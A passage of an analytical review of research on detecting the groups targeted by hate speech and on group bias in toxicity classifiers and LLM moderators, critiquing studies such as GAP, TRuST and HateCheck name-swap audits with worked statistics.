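They say their loss matches the difference in accuracy one-to-one, which is too strong. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 for both posts in group A, and 0.9 for one post and 0.4 for the other in group B. Since 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.9 × 0.4, the average unweighted errors are identical, so the penalty would be zero. But at a threshold of 0.5, the model is right about both posts in group A and only one in group B, an accuracy gap of 50 percentage points. It would take experiments to tell whether the loss works as a substitute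 for the accuracy gap in practice.

### What the loss changed on the MHS corpus

Gupta and colleagues tested GAP on seven racial groups in the MHS corpus. They used DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, and trained only the layers they added on top. They compared GAP with a loss containing only the total error and with CLA, an existing fairness loss meant to equalise how often a model misses each group.

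They scored the results by balanced accuracy, the average of two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of posts about a group that the model identifies, which is the same as recall. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of the remaining posts for which it correctly leaves the group out. These are the balanced accuracies in per cent:

| Group | Posts | Total error only | CLA | GAP |
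|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 22,899 | 86.9 | 85.3 | 83.9 |
| White | 9,797 | 75.0 | 80.4 | 82.6 |
| Middle Eastern | 9,450 | 84.9 | 84.6 | 83.4 |
| Latino | 8,497 | 81.1 | 81.7 | 83.5 |
| Asian | 7,025 | 80.3 | 82.5 | 83.2 |
| Native American | 2,819 | 65.0 | 73.9 | 79.0 |
| Pacific Islander | 2,358 | 67.9 | 74.9 | 78.3 |
| **Average** | | **77.3** | **80.5** | **82.0** |
| **Largest gap** | | **21.9** | **11.4** | **5.5** |

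The gap between the best and worst groups fell from 21.9 points to 5.5. The largest gap varied by only about a point over five training runs, so the improvement was not due to chance. Most of the narrowing came from higher scores for Native Americans, Pacific Islanders and white people. A little came from lower scores for Black people, down three points, and Middle Eastern people, down one and a half.

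GAP also raised average performance, which is surprising because a fairness penalty usually lowers it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the group errors give the model extra information. Alternatively, the model trained on total error alone may have stopped at a poor solution that almost any extra emphasis on the rare groups would have improved. GAP increased training time only from 54 minutes to 73.

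The number of posts targeting a group explains only part of its score. White and Middle Eastern people had nearly equal numbers of posts, but their scores were ten points apart with the ordinary loss. Gupta and colleagues conclude that some groups are harder to identify than others, but their tests on pairs of groups show that which group is harder depends on which other groups are included. When white and Latino people were the only targets, the model trained with the ordinary loss scored higher on white people (88.9 against 82.2). With all seven groups, it scored higher on Latino people (81.1 against 75.0).

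The posts about the rarest groups may also be unusual in that many of them cover several groups at once. Most posts in the experiment (83%) have one racial target, but 1,103 have six and 690 have all seven. If the posts with six targets mostly leave out white people, as the comment about discrimination in hiring does, then about 1,790 of the 2,819 posts about Native Americans cover all or nearly all racial groups, as do about three quarters of those about Pacific Islanders. The model would then have learned mainly to recognise posts about non-white people in general. It could still miss a post about one tribe's land claim, and this weakness would not be visible in the improved score.

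Every post in the experiment has at least one racial target, so the scores also don't measure how often the model would wrongly identify a racial target in a post that has none.

### Equal error rates and equal accuracy

Accuracy parity, the criterion GAP is named after, requires a model to be equally accurate for every group. A well-known alternative, equalized odds, requires the same TPR and TNR for every group. Gupta and colleagues defend picking one criterion by arguing that definitions of fairness can be incompatible. Whether these two are incompatible depends on the base rates, which here are the shares of posts that target each group.

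Let p_g be the base rate for group g. The model's accuracy for the group is:

Accuracy_g = p_g × TPR + (1 − p_g) × TNR

Under equalized odds, TPR and TNR are the same for all groups. Subtracting the accuracy for group 2 from the accuracy for group 1 then leaves:

Accuracy₁ − Accuracy₂ = (p₁ − p₂) × (TPR − TNR)

With GAP, the average TPR was 0.68, and the average balanced accuracy implies an average TNR of about 0.96. Suppose a model had exactly these rates for every group, so that it satisfied equalized odds. About 51% of the posts target Black people and 5% target Pacific Islanders, so:

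- Accuracy for Black people: 0.51 × 0.68 + 0.49 × 0.96 ≈ 0.82
- Accuracy for Pacific Islanders: 0.05 × 0.68 + 0.95 × 0.96 ≈ 0.95

The accuracy gap is 13 points, which matches the formula (0.46 × 0.28 ≈ 0.13). The model detects both groups equally well, but its accuracy is higher for Pacific Islanders because nearly all the posts don't target them and are easy to classify correctly, so equalized odds and accuracy parity conflict here.

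But the right-hand side of the formula is a product, so it is zero if either factor is zero. If TPR and TNR are both 0.85, accuracy is 0.85 for every group, whatever its base rate. A theorem stating that the two criteria conflict whenever base rates differ would therefore be false without the added condition that TPR and TNR are unequal.

A perfect model falls under this exception, with both rates at 1. An imperfect model can too, because lowering the threshold for a group raises its TPR and reduces its TNR, and the two rates are usually equal at some threshold. But they must be equal at the same value for every group. If they are equal at 0.90 for Black people and 0.80 for Native Americans, the developer would have to improve the model for Native Americans or deliberately make it worse for Black people.

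The conflict does not arise in Gupta and colleagues' results, because they measured balanced accuracy. This is the average of the true positive and true negative rates, so it does not depend on the base rate. Equalized odds requires both rates to be equal across groups, so a model that satisfies it also has equal balanced accuracy for every group.

A model can have the same balanced accuracy for two groups even if it misses posts about one more often than the other. If its TPR is 0.9 and its TNR is 0.7 for one group, and the rates are swapped for the other, its balanced accuracy is 0.8 for both. But it misses 10% of the posts about the first group and 30% of the posts about the second. The 5.5-point gap is therefore consistent with fairly equal treatment, but it doesn't guarantee that the model misses each group about equally often.

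Plain accuracy would have been a worse choice. A model that never identified Pacific Islanders as a target would be 95% accurate for them, which is higher than a useful model is likely to reach for Black people. Accuracy parity, taken literally, could then push developers to improve the model for Black people while the model still ignored Pacific Islanders.

### The same comment in training and test data

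Gupta and colleagues describe their source as a dataset of 135,556 posts. According to Hugging Face, the dataset has 135,556 rows but only 39,565 comments, because each row holds one annotator's answers about one comment.

The 44,816 "posts" in the experiment are the rows with a racial target. The entire public dataset has only 39,565 comments, so at least 5,251 of those rows must repeat a comment from another row. The real number is probably much higher, since many of the comments have nothing to do with race.

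This matters because Gupta and colleagues then divided the rows into training and test data, about 80% to 20%. They balanced the division by label but mention no step to keep rows from the same comment together. If the division was otherwise random, a comment with k rows would land on both sides with probability:

1 − 0.8^k − 0.2^k

If a comment has three rows, the chance that they are split between the training and test data is 0.48. The chance that a given test row from such a comment has the same text in the training data is higher, at 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. Much of the test text may therefore also appear word for word in the training data.

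Repetition of this kind usually inflates scores, because a model can memorise a comment instead of identifying whom it concerns. All three losses used the same data, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the scores themselves, but not completely reliable. GAP trains the model to make fewer errors on rare groups, which it can do by memorising a few hundred comments about Native Americans. The 14-point gain for that group might be smaller on new comments.

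Disagreement among annotators has the opposite effect. Identical text can appear with "Native American" marked in one row and not in the next, so no model can get both rows right.

Sachdeva and colleagues avoided both problems by combining the annotators' answers into one label per comment before splitting the data. Anyone repeating the GAP experiment could do the same, or use the dataset's comment numbers to keep all the rows for a comment on the same side of the split. Until then, the reduction from 21.9 to 5.5 points is good evidence that the loss works as intended, but weaker evidence of how fair the model would be on new posts.

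### Is a missed group as bad as a wrongly named one?

Gupta and colleagues regard misses and false alarms as equally harmful because a target label is neither good nor bad in itself, so they chose accuracy parity. Atil and colleagues, however, consider misses worse than false alarms in toxicity detection.

The GAP loss penalizes some mistakes more than others. Its weights penalize missing a post about Native Americans about 15 times as much as an equally confident false alarm about them. For Black people, who are the target of about half the posts, the two penalties are nearly the same. Balanced accuracy also weights mistakes unequally. Mistaking a post about Latino people for one about Black people lowers the average score 2.3 times as much as the opposite mistake, because there are fewer posts about Latino people. The measure gives equal weight to the two error rates within each group rather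 than to every mistake, which may be a reasonable policy for protecting small groups.

How much the assumption matters can be estimated from the averages over the seven groups:

| Loss | Precision | Recall | False alarms per 1,000 posts about a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total error only | 0.71 | 0.58 | 239 |
| CLA | 0.54 | 0.71 | 604 |
| GAP | 0.79 | 0.68 | 187 |

(The last column treats the averages as if they came from one typical group, so it is only approximate.)

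For every 1,000 posts about a group, CLA correctly finds about 31 more than GAP but also raises 417 more false alarms. A moderator should prefer CLA only if a miss is at least 14 times as bad as a false alarm. That could be true when the posts are threats of violence and a person checks each one. For most other purposes, GAP looks better even if misses are several times worse than false alarms, so Gupta and colleagues' result does not depend much on their claim that the two errors are equally harmful.

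Researchers who only want to count posts need misses and false alarms to be about equal, because the two cancel out in a total. The number of posts a model attributes to a group, divided by the true number, equals recall divided by precision. With GAP this is 0.68 / 0.79, or about 0.87, so a researcher would undercount the posts about a typical group by 13%. With CLA it is about 1.32, an overcount of nearly a third. The errors also differ between groups, so a ranking of the most targeted groups could be wrong even if the overall total were about right. Labelling a random sample of posts by hand would let the researcher estimate the ratio for each group and correct the counts.

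## How the targeted group changes judgements of toxicity

"They belong in the kitchen" states a fact if "they" are chefs but is an insult if "they" are women. Who a post targets can therefore be good evidence of whether it is toxic, even though a post's target and its toxicity are separate properties.

Mentioning a group can also mislead a detector. A detector trained on many insults containing the word "gay" may flag a harmless post because it contains that word, even though mentioning the group does not make the post any more hostile.

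### Judging toxicity separately for each group

A system can use the target by estimating it first and then judging how toxic the post would be for each possible target. If x is the post, t is its target, and each post has at most one target, then:

P(toxic | x) = Σ P(t | x) × P(toxic | x, t)

The sum includes every possible target, as well as the case of no target. Suppose a system assigns a 70% probability that the sentence about the kitchen concerns women and a 30% probability that it concerns chefs. If the sentence's probability of being toxic is 0.9 in the first case and 0.02 in the second, the total is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 0.64. Errors in detecting the target therefore affect the toxicity judgement.

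Gupta, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Same Same, But Different*, built a system for the second factor. They trained one model on 48,588 Civil Comments comments that involved men, women or both. It has three outputs: whether a comment is toxic at all, toxic towards men, and toxic towards women. The outputs share a layer that can learn what all abuse has in common. Each output also has its own layers, which can learn the insults used mainly against one group.

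Programs of this type normally need an answer to every question for every comment. "I hate men" is not toxic towards women, so it would enter the training data as a non-toxic example for the women's output, which would then learn that "I hate" is harmless. Gupta and colleagues call this label contamination. They avoid it by ignoring a comment when training the output for a group that the comment doesn't concern. These are the shares of toxic test comments that each method found:

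| Training method | Comments about men | Comments about women |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate classifiers | 23.8% | 23.6% |
| One program, with irrelevant comments labelled non-toxic | 4.2% | 2.8% |
| One program, with irrelevant comments ignored | 28.7% | 31.2% |

Contamination clearly does a lot of damage, but the benefit of knowing the group is much less clear. The best program's general output, which ignores the group, found 29.0% of all the toxic comments, almost the same as the two specialised outputs. Even the best method missed about 70% of toxic comments, and its overall accuracy of 86% is roughly what a program would get by labelling every comment non-toxic.

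The program also needs a label for the group a comment targets before it can choose an output, and the researchers supplied human labels. In their later paper on target detection, Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real posts come without such labels, though user reports may sometimes provide them.

### Judging by the views of the group's members

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, use the target to decide whose opinion to predict. They argue that members of a group are usually well placed to judge whether a statement harms it, because they would suffer the harm and have the most experience of it. Majority voting can hide their view. (By "target group" they mean a group that a text may harm, which is narrower than the MHS definition.)

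Their system has two parts. The first is a version of the language model GPT-2, trained on Social Bias Frames, that generates the names of the groups a text targets. The second predicts how offensive a particular person would find the text, from 0 to 4. Its inputs are the text, a short description of the person, such as "a 55-64 year old white female", and the person's answers to a survey about life online. The system then selects the annotators who belong to the predicted target group and predicts their ratings.

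The typical error in predicting the average rating by members of the target group was 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a baseline that saw only the text. This is a decent improvement, given that the first part named exactly the right groups in only 58 of the 100 texts the researchers checked by hand.

The improvement depended on survey answers as well as demographics. Across all annotators, the typical error in predicting one person's rating was 0.88 points from the text alone, and adding the person's race left it at 0.88. Adding only the person's opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem gave 0.87. Combining race, that opinion and the types of social media the person used reduced the error to 0.79, and using all the demographic and survey answers reduced it to 0.69. Race may matter more for comments about race, which this average doesn't isolate. But the figures support Fleisig and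 colleagues' warning against treating a group as if all its members thought alike. They recommend using predictions to find texts that more members of a group should read, not to replace asking them.

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) cites earlier work on a hate speech corpus in which annotators labelled comments differently when the comments targeted a group they identified with. The difference could come from knowledge, as when a Jewish reader recognises an antisemitic code word that others miss, or from greater sensitivity to criticism. The ratings look the same in both cases, so someone has to read the comments to tell which explanation applies.

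Annotators' labels also vary with their opinions of the group a post mentions. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) asked 857 American adults how friendly, helpful, violent and intelligent they considered a typical member of each of eight groups. The participants then labelled 56 Gab posts that mentioned those groups. For each extra point of perceived competence on an eight-point scale, they applied the hate speech label about 3% more often to posts mentioning the group, or about 23% more often from one end of the scale to the other (1.03^7). Perceived warmth had no significant effect.

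So a person who thinks poorly of a group's abilities seems slightly less likely to see a post about that group as an attack. The researchers deliberately chose posts on which expert annotators disagreed, so the effect may well be smaller for blatant insults. Still, the effect means human labels are not a neutral standard for measuring how a detector treats different groups.

### Giving a model the target in TRuST

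TRuST offers a fairly direct test of whether knowing the target helps, since its annotators had instructions to consider the target when judging toxicity. Atil and colleagues asked models to classify texts as toxic or non-toxic, with and without the name of the target group:

| Model | F1 without target | F1 with target | Recall without target | Recall with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
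| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| o4-mini | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Neither the extra information nor asking the language models to take on the identity of the target group improved toxicity detection. Atil and colleagues report no differences between the methods, which is fair for most of the models but not for GPT-4o and Sonnet. About 465 of the 982 test texts are toxic, so GPT-4o's lower recall means it missed roughly 80 more of them.

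For most models, the likely explanation is that the text already makes the target clear. For example, "All Jews should be killed" names Jewish people, so telling a model that they are the target adds no information.

The drop for GPT-4o and Sonnet is harder to explain. Many of the test texts are toxic without having a target, so a model that finds no target might too readily label a text harmless. But the drop may have nothing to do with targets. Recall also fell, to 0.71 and 0.67, when Atil and colleagues prompted the same two models to reason step by step without naming a target. Both models may be less likely to answer "toxic" when the prompt is more elaborate.

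These results show that a separate label for the target is mostly redundant on texts like these, not that the target is irrelevant to toxicity. A better test would use only sentences like the one about the kitchen, where the words leave the target open and the correct judgement of toxicity depends on who the target is.

### False alarms from the names of groups

The best-known example of a group's name causing an error dates from 2018, when Dixon and colleagues examined classifiers trained on online comments. According to Davani and colleagues, so much of the hate speech on social media contained the word "gay" that the models tended to classify "I am gay" as hate speech. The word did predict hate in the training posts, but the models had too few harmless examples to learn that the word itself did not make a post hateful.

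*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters, which remove text before a language model learns from it, and three guardrails, which block harmful text while a model is in use. All seven were tested on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Llama-Guard, Meta's guardrail, flagged 38.1% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Three other systems showed similar gaps. These four systems flagged sentences mentioning transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as those mentioning cisgender people.

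The group's name explains only part of the gap. The rates cover only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, and the sentences about the two groups were different. One filter, a list of sexual vocabulary, matched 76.8% of the transgender mentions and 48.5% of the cisgender ones. Either sexual words are more common on web pages that mention transgender people, or the list includes some words for the group itself. In the first case, a guardrail could be reacting to the sexual content.

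Two linguistics students who read 500 of the sentences would have kept 91.3% of the content that the guardrails flagged. This suggests a lot of over-flagging, but it is not a false-alarm rate for ordinary text, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The guardrails also check for problems unrelated to toxicity, such as copyright and privacy breaches.

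A model can have a high false-alarm rate without being especially sensitive to group names. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models as moderators on about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks, including harmless statements about groups from TOXIGEN. Averaged over the benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, including a writer's innocent remark about themselves. But a model that flags nearly everything will flag harmless remarks whether or not they mention a group. GPT-5.4-mini flagged only about 10% of the harmless items, though it missed 19% of the harmful ones.

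*Same Sentence, Different Construct*, the November 2026 study that swapped group names in HateCheck sentences, attributes most of GLM's apparent bias on sentences about Black people to the choice of test sentences. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. However, eight of its 13 false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some of its groups. On sentences that were identical apart from the group's name, GLM's excess false-alarm rate for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 7.8.

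The errors still harm the people who use these words among themselves. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how models moderate reclaimed slurs, found that the guardrail WildGuard almost never recognised a use as reclaimed. In another of the audit's tests, a model put reclaimed and derogatory uses in largely the same categories of harm.

### Nine language models on the same comments

Sachdeva and Boudol looked for differences between groups on a larger scale. They had nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, use the MHS form to rate 5,990 comments from the corpus. At least four people had labelled each comment, and at least 75% of them had agreed on a single target.

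The researchers kept the comments' hatefulness scores and the difficulty of each item from the human ratings on the MHS scale. They then added a term to the scale's equation:

log(p_nijkm / p_nij(k−1)m) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k − β_jm

As before, θ_n is the hatefulness of the comment, and α_j is the general tendency of rater j, now a language model, to give less hateful ratings. The new term, β_jm, is the model's additional tendency to do so when the comment targets group m. If a model were stricter or more lenient than people by the same amount for every group, all its β terms would be zero. A β of −0.22 for a group would make the model's odds of giving the more hateful rating e^0.22, or about 1.25, times as high as expected.

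Nine models and 14 groups give 126 of these terms, of which 82 were statistically significant. At the 10% significance level, the loosest the researchers mark, chance alone would produce about 13. All nine models applied a lower threshold for hatefulness to comments targeting Muslims, and most did the same for comments targeting Jewish people. Most applied a higher threshold to comments targeting gay people. Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 had the largest number of significant terms.

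"Higher" here means higher than the model's own usual threshold. In a separate test on 70 comments, all nine models gave hateful ratings more readily than the median human rater. A model could therefore apply a higher threshold than usual to comments targeting gay people and still rate them more harshly than most people would.

The human baseline can show that models and people treat the groups differently, but not which of them is right. Suppose the human raters underrated hostility to Muslims, so that θ is too low by an amount b for comments about them. A model that judged every group correctly would then rate these comments higher than the equation predicts, and the estimated β would be −b. The model would look oversensitive because of an error in the human ratings. Davani and colleagues' results on stereotypes make such an error a real possibility. A faulty baseline would explain why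 all nine models differ from people in the same direction for Muslims, but similar safety training at different companies could also explain it.

Comparisons between models are more reliable because all nine rated comments on the same human scale. When we subtract one model's β for a group from another's, b cancels out. For comments targeting Black people, the more capable models generally had higher thresholds than usual, while the less capable ones had lower thresholds. The models therefore can't all be making the right adjustment for that group, regardless of how the human raters judged the comments.

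Sachdeva and Boudol also read the comments on which models and people disagreed most, and concluded that the models tend to apply the "hate speech" label whenever negative language appears near the name of a group. They suspect safety training is the cause. This looks like a milder form of the "I am gay" error. But the models can also be less sensitive than people. One comment swore at an immigrant and demanded that they learn the language. About 65% of the human raters considered it dehumanising, compared with two of the nine models.

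### Swapping the group in a fixed sentence

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* reduces the dependence on human ratings by comparing a model's verdicts with each other. It uses 421 HateCheck templates, 325 of them hateful, that exist in identical form for all seven groups and have the same correct answer for each. For every template, the researchers subtracted the model's average error on the other six groups from its error on the group in question:

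excess error for group g = average over templates of (e_g − average e for the other six groups)

Here e is 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right. A sentence that the model gets wrong for all seven groups contributes nothing, because the group made no difference. A sentence that it gets wrong only for women contributes 1 to the total for women.

Every model in the test had a balanced accuracy above 0.95, but Hy4, a Chinese language model, missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. It missed 32 of the 325 hateful sentences about women, including "Women are just so sickening." The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek's model and 1.6 for GLM. MiniMax's gap of 0.6 points was not statistically significant.

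The models also gave a short reason for each verdict, and the reasons changed with the group. DeepSeek's reason for its verdict on "I have so much disdain for these women" was that the sentence "does not include a protected characteristic target". When "trans people" replaced "women", its reason was that the sentence targeted a protected group. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as dislike of one person, but described the version about trans people as an attack on a group. Hy4's reasons differed in this way in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the sentence about women but got at least one other group right.

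Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt did not significantly change the gap for women, even though the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's excess misses for women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points. But the definition does not mention immigration status, and Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4's stated reasons sometimes included the fact that immigrants were not on the list.

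Some of the differences in how posts about women are judged may be defensible. "Woman" is the ordinary word for an adult female, so the writer of "I really am just going to murder that woman" may be angry at somebody who happens to be female. A writer who says "that trans person" has chosen to mention the trait, so under the MHS wording that version of the threat is more plausibly "based on" gender. HateCheck counts both versions as hateful, but an annotator could reasonably disagree. This reasoning does not apply to "Women are just so sickening", which is plainly about women in general.

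Hy4's verdicts on other sentences also make its stated reason less convincing. All four models wrongly called some attacks on individuals hate speech, such as "You are human garbage", which names no group. If Hy4 consistently exempted abuse of individuals, it should have exempted that sentence too. A model's explanation may not describe what caused its verdict, but comparing the explanation with the model's other verdicts can show that it is not applying one rule to everyone.

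The sentences are short and artificial, and all four models come from Chinese companies, so the gap may differ in size for real posts or other models. The design still isolates the effect of a group's name better than Stranisci and colleagues' comparison does, because only the name changes between sentences.

### Telling a justified difference from a bias

Judging the same words differently for different groups is justified if the group changes what the words mean or do, and if the same reason would apply in similar cases. "They belong in the kitchen" is judged differently for women and chefs because it repeats an old argument for keeping women out of other work, and no such argument exists about chefs. By the same reasoning, "they belong at home with the children" should demean women more than men. The explanation that "women like you" refers to an individual fails this test if the model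 does not apply it to "trans people like you".

Swapping group names doesn't show whether a detector is right when the group changes the meaning of a sentence. If a detector flags the kitchen sentence for women but not for men, a test based on equal verdicts would count a sensible distinction as an error. People have to decide the correct answer for each version separately, preferably with help from members of the groups concerned. Where those members disagree, there may be no single correct answer.

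On real posts, researchers also need to compare error rates. The false-alarm rate for a group g is:

harmless posts about g that the detector flags / all harmless posts about g

Suppose a detector classifies 1,000 posts about Muslims and 1,000 about Christians:

| | Muslims | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts | 300 | 100 |
| Toxic posts that the detector flags | 270 | 90 |
| Harmless posts | 700 | 900 |
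| Harmless posts that the detector flags | 140 | 18 |
| **Recall** | **90%** | **90%** |
| **False-alarm rate** | **20%** | **2%** |

The detector flags 41% of the posts about Muslims and about 11% of those about Christians. Part of the difference is justified, because a larger share of the posts about Muslims in this collection are toxic. The rest comes from a false-alarm rate that is ten times as high for posts about Muslims as for posts about Christians.

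If annotators had recorded targets only for toxic posts, the detector would look fair, because researchers would find 90% recall for both groups but couldn't calculate either group's false-alarm rate.
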